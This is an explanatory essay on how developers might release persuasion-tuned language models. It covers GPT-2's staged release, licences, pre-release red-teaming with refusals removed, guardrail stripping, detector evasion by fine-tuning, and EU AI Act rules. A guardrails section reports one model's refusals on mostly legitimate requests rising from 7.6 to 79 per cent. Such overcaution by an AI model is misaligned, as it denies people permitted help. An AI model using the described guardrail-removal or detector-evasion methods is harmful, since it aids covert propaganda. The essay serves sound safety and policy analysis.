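The slowest step in publishing a note on X is getting enough volunteers to rate it. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and 54 per cent of the notes still waiting for a decision have fewer than that. A more persuasive model might win over a few more of the volunteers who read its notes, but it can't provide more volunteers to rate them.

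## What can developers do short of full release, and what do the rules require?

A team that has tuned a model to persuade can publish only parts of its work, share the rest with a few outsiders, attach conditions, or delay release. European law leaves nearly all of these choices to the team, because its rules for general-purpose models depend on how much computing power went into training, and persuasion tuning uses very little.

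### The parts of a release

| Part | What an attacker gains from it | What other researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Knowledge of which methods work, including prompts that need no tuning | Any basis for judging the result |
| Code | Time saved on programming | The exact procedure, including mistakes the paper doesn't mention |
| Persuasion data (texts, with readers' opinions before and after) | The expensive ingredient for a reward model or a tuned chatbot | The means to recheck the results or train a comparable model |
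| Reward model | A way to pick the most persuasive draft from any chatbot, or to train one | The chance to find out what it rewards, such as false claims |
| Tuned checkpoint | A model ready to use, with whatever skill the tuning put into its weights | The chance to test that model on new questions |

Anyone who has the persuasion data and the code can train a new reward model and use it to tune a chatbot. Withholding the checkpoint but publishing the data therefore only makes some extra work for an attacker. A team worried about misuse should first consider whether to release the data, but that is also what other scientists need most. The stray rows in the 2024 debunking study might never have been found if the researchers had kept their file private.

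A team could publish each participant's opinion before and after the conversation, and which version of the model they talked to, but withhold the conversations. Other researchers could then recompute the average effects. Nobody could train a reward model on this data, because a reward model learns from the text. But outsiders couldn't check what the chatbot told people or how much of it was false. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar, to protect participants' privacy.

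### The staged release of GPT-2

The best-known attempt to hold back a text generator began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuse the company expected, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

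The company then released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from three of them.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published (weights) | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest version because credibility had risen only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.91. But OpenAI had itself published the version it was comparing against, and judging each release against the last can hide a large total increase. Credibility had risen by 0.84 points since May, more than four times the last increase.

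OpenAI used the nine months for research. In May it published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, so that others could work on detection without the larger models' weights. Four research organisations studied the unreleased model. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and showed that the model could write propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more.

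By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release deserves little credit for this. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and two master's students at Brown University put their own copy of the largest version online before OpenAI released the original. GPT-2 was also not very useful to a propagandist, because only about half its samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit.

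The American digital rights group EFF thought the release strategy could have been much better, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model. It objected that OpenAI hinted at dangers without providing evidence. A team that withholds a persuasive checkpoint today could answer that objection by publishing its measurements of how much the model changes people's opinions.

OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service and never published its weights. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model. Their purposes were much more varied than disinformation, and included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's output because it expected propagandists to write long misleading articles. In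 a pilot study, the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater risk.

OpenAI could revise its safeguards because every request passed through its servers. A team that publishes weights has to predict misuse correctly before release, and OpenAI's record suggests this is hard.

Releasing small versions first makes less sense for models tuned to persuade, because the tuning can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one. A team could instead start with the paper and some sample messages, then let people use the model through a website. It would publish the weights last, because that step can't be reversed, and only if early use and further tests gave no cause for concern.

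### Vetted access, licences and use policies

OpenAI's partnerships and the arrangement for the largest version of Grover were both forms of vetted access. OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement for other organisations to use when sharing models.

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a much lighter form of control. Apertus is a family of open models whose development is led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. People must accept an acceptable use policy before they can download a model. The website records their agreement, and the developers can later send them updates. This helps the developers reach honest users, but a propagandist can also accept the policy and download the model.

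Licence terms are hard to enforce. Suppose a team released a model like the one that Singh and colleagues trained on company tweets, under a licence that banned political campaigning. To enforce the ban, the team would have to discover that a campaign was using the model, show that the posts came from it, identify the people responsible and sue them somewhere that a judgment would have any effect. Investigators could only guess which model had written CopyCop's articles, and a court order would have little effect on someone in Moscow working for Russian military intelligence.

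Other companies are in a better position to act. The website that hosts a model can take down copies that break the licence, and a company that rents out computers can close a customer's account. Neither can stop a propagandist from running a copy on their own machine.

A licence has most effect on organisations with something to lose, such as political consultancies and advertising agencies. This is useful because firms that sell influence may be among the first to want a persuasion-tuned model. But a ban on political campaigning is poorly suited to preventing deception. It would bar an honest council candidate from using the model to improve a leaflet, and arguably allow someone else to use it to spread a false story about vaccines. A ban on deceiving people would target the danger more directly, but it would be even harder to enforce because the developer would also have to prove that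 the user knew the claim was false.

### What to test before release

Before releasing Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues tested the candidate models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian because it is a less-resourced language, one with relatively little text for models to learn from. For scenarios with a malicious user, including disinformation, they also tested versions with the refusals removed, to see what the models could do regardless of what the official versions would refuse. The head of safety then recommended whether to release the models.

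In one test, the attacker wanted to run an influence operation in a less-resourced language and asked for invented biographies, social media posts and short articles. The testers couldn't produce text that got past common free detectors. They also tested whether the models repeated false stories that propagandists had spread online, or took sides over disputed territories, and found very little of either.

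These results are only partly reassuring. The first test measured whether a detector would flag the text, not whether a reader would believe it, and cheap fine-tuning on ordinary tweets can make a good commercial detector no better than guessing. The models were also less reliable in the less-resourced language. Only in that language did they fail to warn users consistently about harmful health advice, and only there were they less reliable when testers asked about a lawsuit that had never happened. Xu and colleagues decided that neither problem should block the release, partly because other widely used open models did worse. That is a reasonable judgement about marginal risk, but people who speak that language would still get less reliable answers.

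A team releasing a persuasion-tuned model would also have to measure its effect on people, which takes more participants than one might expect. Suppose that changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is an assumption, and that the team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 2.3 points, about what the reward model added to Llama. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

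n ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

which gives about 1,200 people for the tuned model and 1,200 for the untuned one. Testing true and false claims separately would double the total. A small team may not be able to afford this, and a test on 200 people that finds "no significant difference" would tell it almost nothing.

### Do built-in protections last?

So far, people who have a model's weights can usually remove its guardrails, which is why the Apertus team tests versions without them. Developers could still make removal more laborious, and removal can damage the model, as it may have done to CopyCop's. These obstacles would deter some casual users, but once one skilled person removes the guardrails and publishes the result, anyone can use it.

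Guardrails can also hinder honest users. In a test made up mostly of requests that deserve an answer, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model refused 7.6 per cent before the developers trained it on preferred answers and 79 per cent afterwards. Some of the requests do deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the exact figures. A fact-checker asking about a hateful rumour would probably meet such refusals often, while a propagandist could remove them. The developers also publish checkpoints from before this stage so that others can inspect every step of the training.

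Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because a model can't reproduce information it wasn't trained on. This may work for some technical knowledge about weapons, but it is much less promising for persuasion, because a model learns to argue from the same books, articles and conversations that teach it to write. Telling the model to use only true arguments offers even less protection, since whoever runs it can delete the instruction.

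### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a significantly harmful way. It also regulates the models behind such systems. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes amendments of June 2026 that moved some deadlines and added prohibitions but kept the Act's basic structure.

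Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or certain other content. Even small models can fall above or below that threshold. The Commission's examples, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, have between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights, and their training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

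Most teams that tune a model for persuasion start with somebody else's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they take on a provider's duties only if the tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A rough calculation shows how far below this persuasion tuning falls. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. The first eight-billion-weight Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

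6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose a team fine-tunes a model of this size on 9,270 conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama, and that each conversation has 2,000 tokens. That takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 270,000 times less than the threshold. For a team that doesn't know how much computing the original took, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models. The tuning would still fall short of this by a factor of about 37,000.

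Developing a small persuasion-tuned model therefore almost never makes developers subject to these rules, however persuasive the model is. Singh and colleagues criticised the Act for this, arguing that a count of operations can't capture a model's effect on society if a small model can learn to persuade better than a much larger one. Their evidence comes mostly from likes, but the experiments with Llama and a reward model also support this point.

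According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who train their own general-purpose model and publish it under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the transparency duties, but not the copyright duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, normally those whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

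### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

Experts wrote the EU's code of practice to help companies comply with the Act. For these advanced models, it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers should assess, alongside mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Harmful manipulation covers the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. The code emphasises conversations with several turns and people who don't realise that someone is influencing them.

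Developers who follow the code have to test a model about as hard as a realistic attacker would, which can include fine-tuning it. They also have to consider how they will distribute the model and how easily others could remove its guardrails. So a company that wanted to publish the weights of a very advanced model couldn't rely only on tests done with the guardrails in place.

The code also lets developers skip outside evaluation if a new model scores no higher than a suitable reference model and creates no new kind of danger. They may ignore minor increases, which could in principle add up over several releases. But the reference model must either have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, which limits this buildup.

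It is less clear what a test for harmful manipulation should look like. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the companies that signed the code were still discussing which scenarios would be realistic. They considered chatbots, other applications and widely circulated AI-generated content. Testing a model's ability to persuade someone in conversation would need quite different experiments from testing its ability to flood a website with articles.

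Signing the code of practice is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission web page, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. Several of the most widely used open model families therefore come from companies that haven't signed. These companies must still obey the Act, but they can show their compliance in other ways.

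### Labels on machine-written text

The Act's labelling rules don't depend on a model's size. Companies that provide text-generating systems must mark the output in a machine-readable form. This rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older ones had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). People who use AI to write about matters of public interest must also clearly disclose that they used it, according to the law firm Cobalt.

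These rules may help readers of honest publications, but they will do little about covert propaganda, since someone who runs a fake newspaper is unlikely to label its articles truthfully. Someone who runs an open model can also turn off a marking program or paraphrase the text. And the duty to mark text falls on the provider of an AI system, such as a chatbot, so it may not apply to a team that publishes only a checkpoint.

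### Is persuasion a severe risk?

The large AI companies also have their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. The companies disagree about whether to include persuasion. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, causing severe harm. The company tested Gemini 3 Pro against this threshold. Its research method includes a comparison group without AI and measures people's behaviour as well as their attitudes, which most of the persuasion experiments did not do.

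In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. So when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that August, the framework no longer required it to test for persuasion.

Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 policy, saying that researchers did not yet understand it well enough. Meta's February 2025 framework focused on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

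There are good reasons not to put persuasion in the same category as biological weapons. Changing people's minds is a normal part of politics, advertising and public health, and persuasion can also be used to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. The measured effects are mostly modest, and some fade within a month. A threshold is also hard to set, because no particular shift in opinion marks the point where ordinary persuasion becomes a catastrophe. With pathogens, a biologist can ask whether a model supplies a missing step in making one.

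Even a small effect on each person could decide a close election if it reached enough voters, and nobody can rerun the election. The harm might also be hard to notice, because it would consist of many slightly changed opinions. For reasons like these, the code of practice treats manipulation as a possible threat to democratic processes and fundamental rights. Some newer models are also more persuasive than older ones.

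The argument about severity matters partly because companies tend to measure what their frameworks list. A company could reasonably decide that persuasion doesn't justify stopping a release and still test each release for it, which would show whether the effect was growing. OpenAI's alternative is to set usage rules and back them with investigations. That is sensible for ChatGPT, because the company can see what users ask for, but it works much less well for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss.
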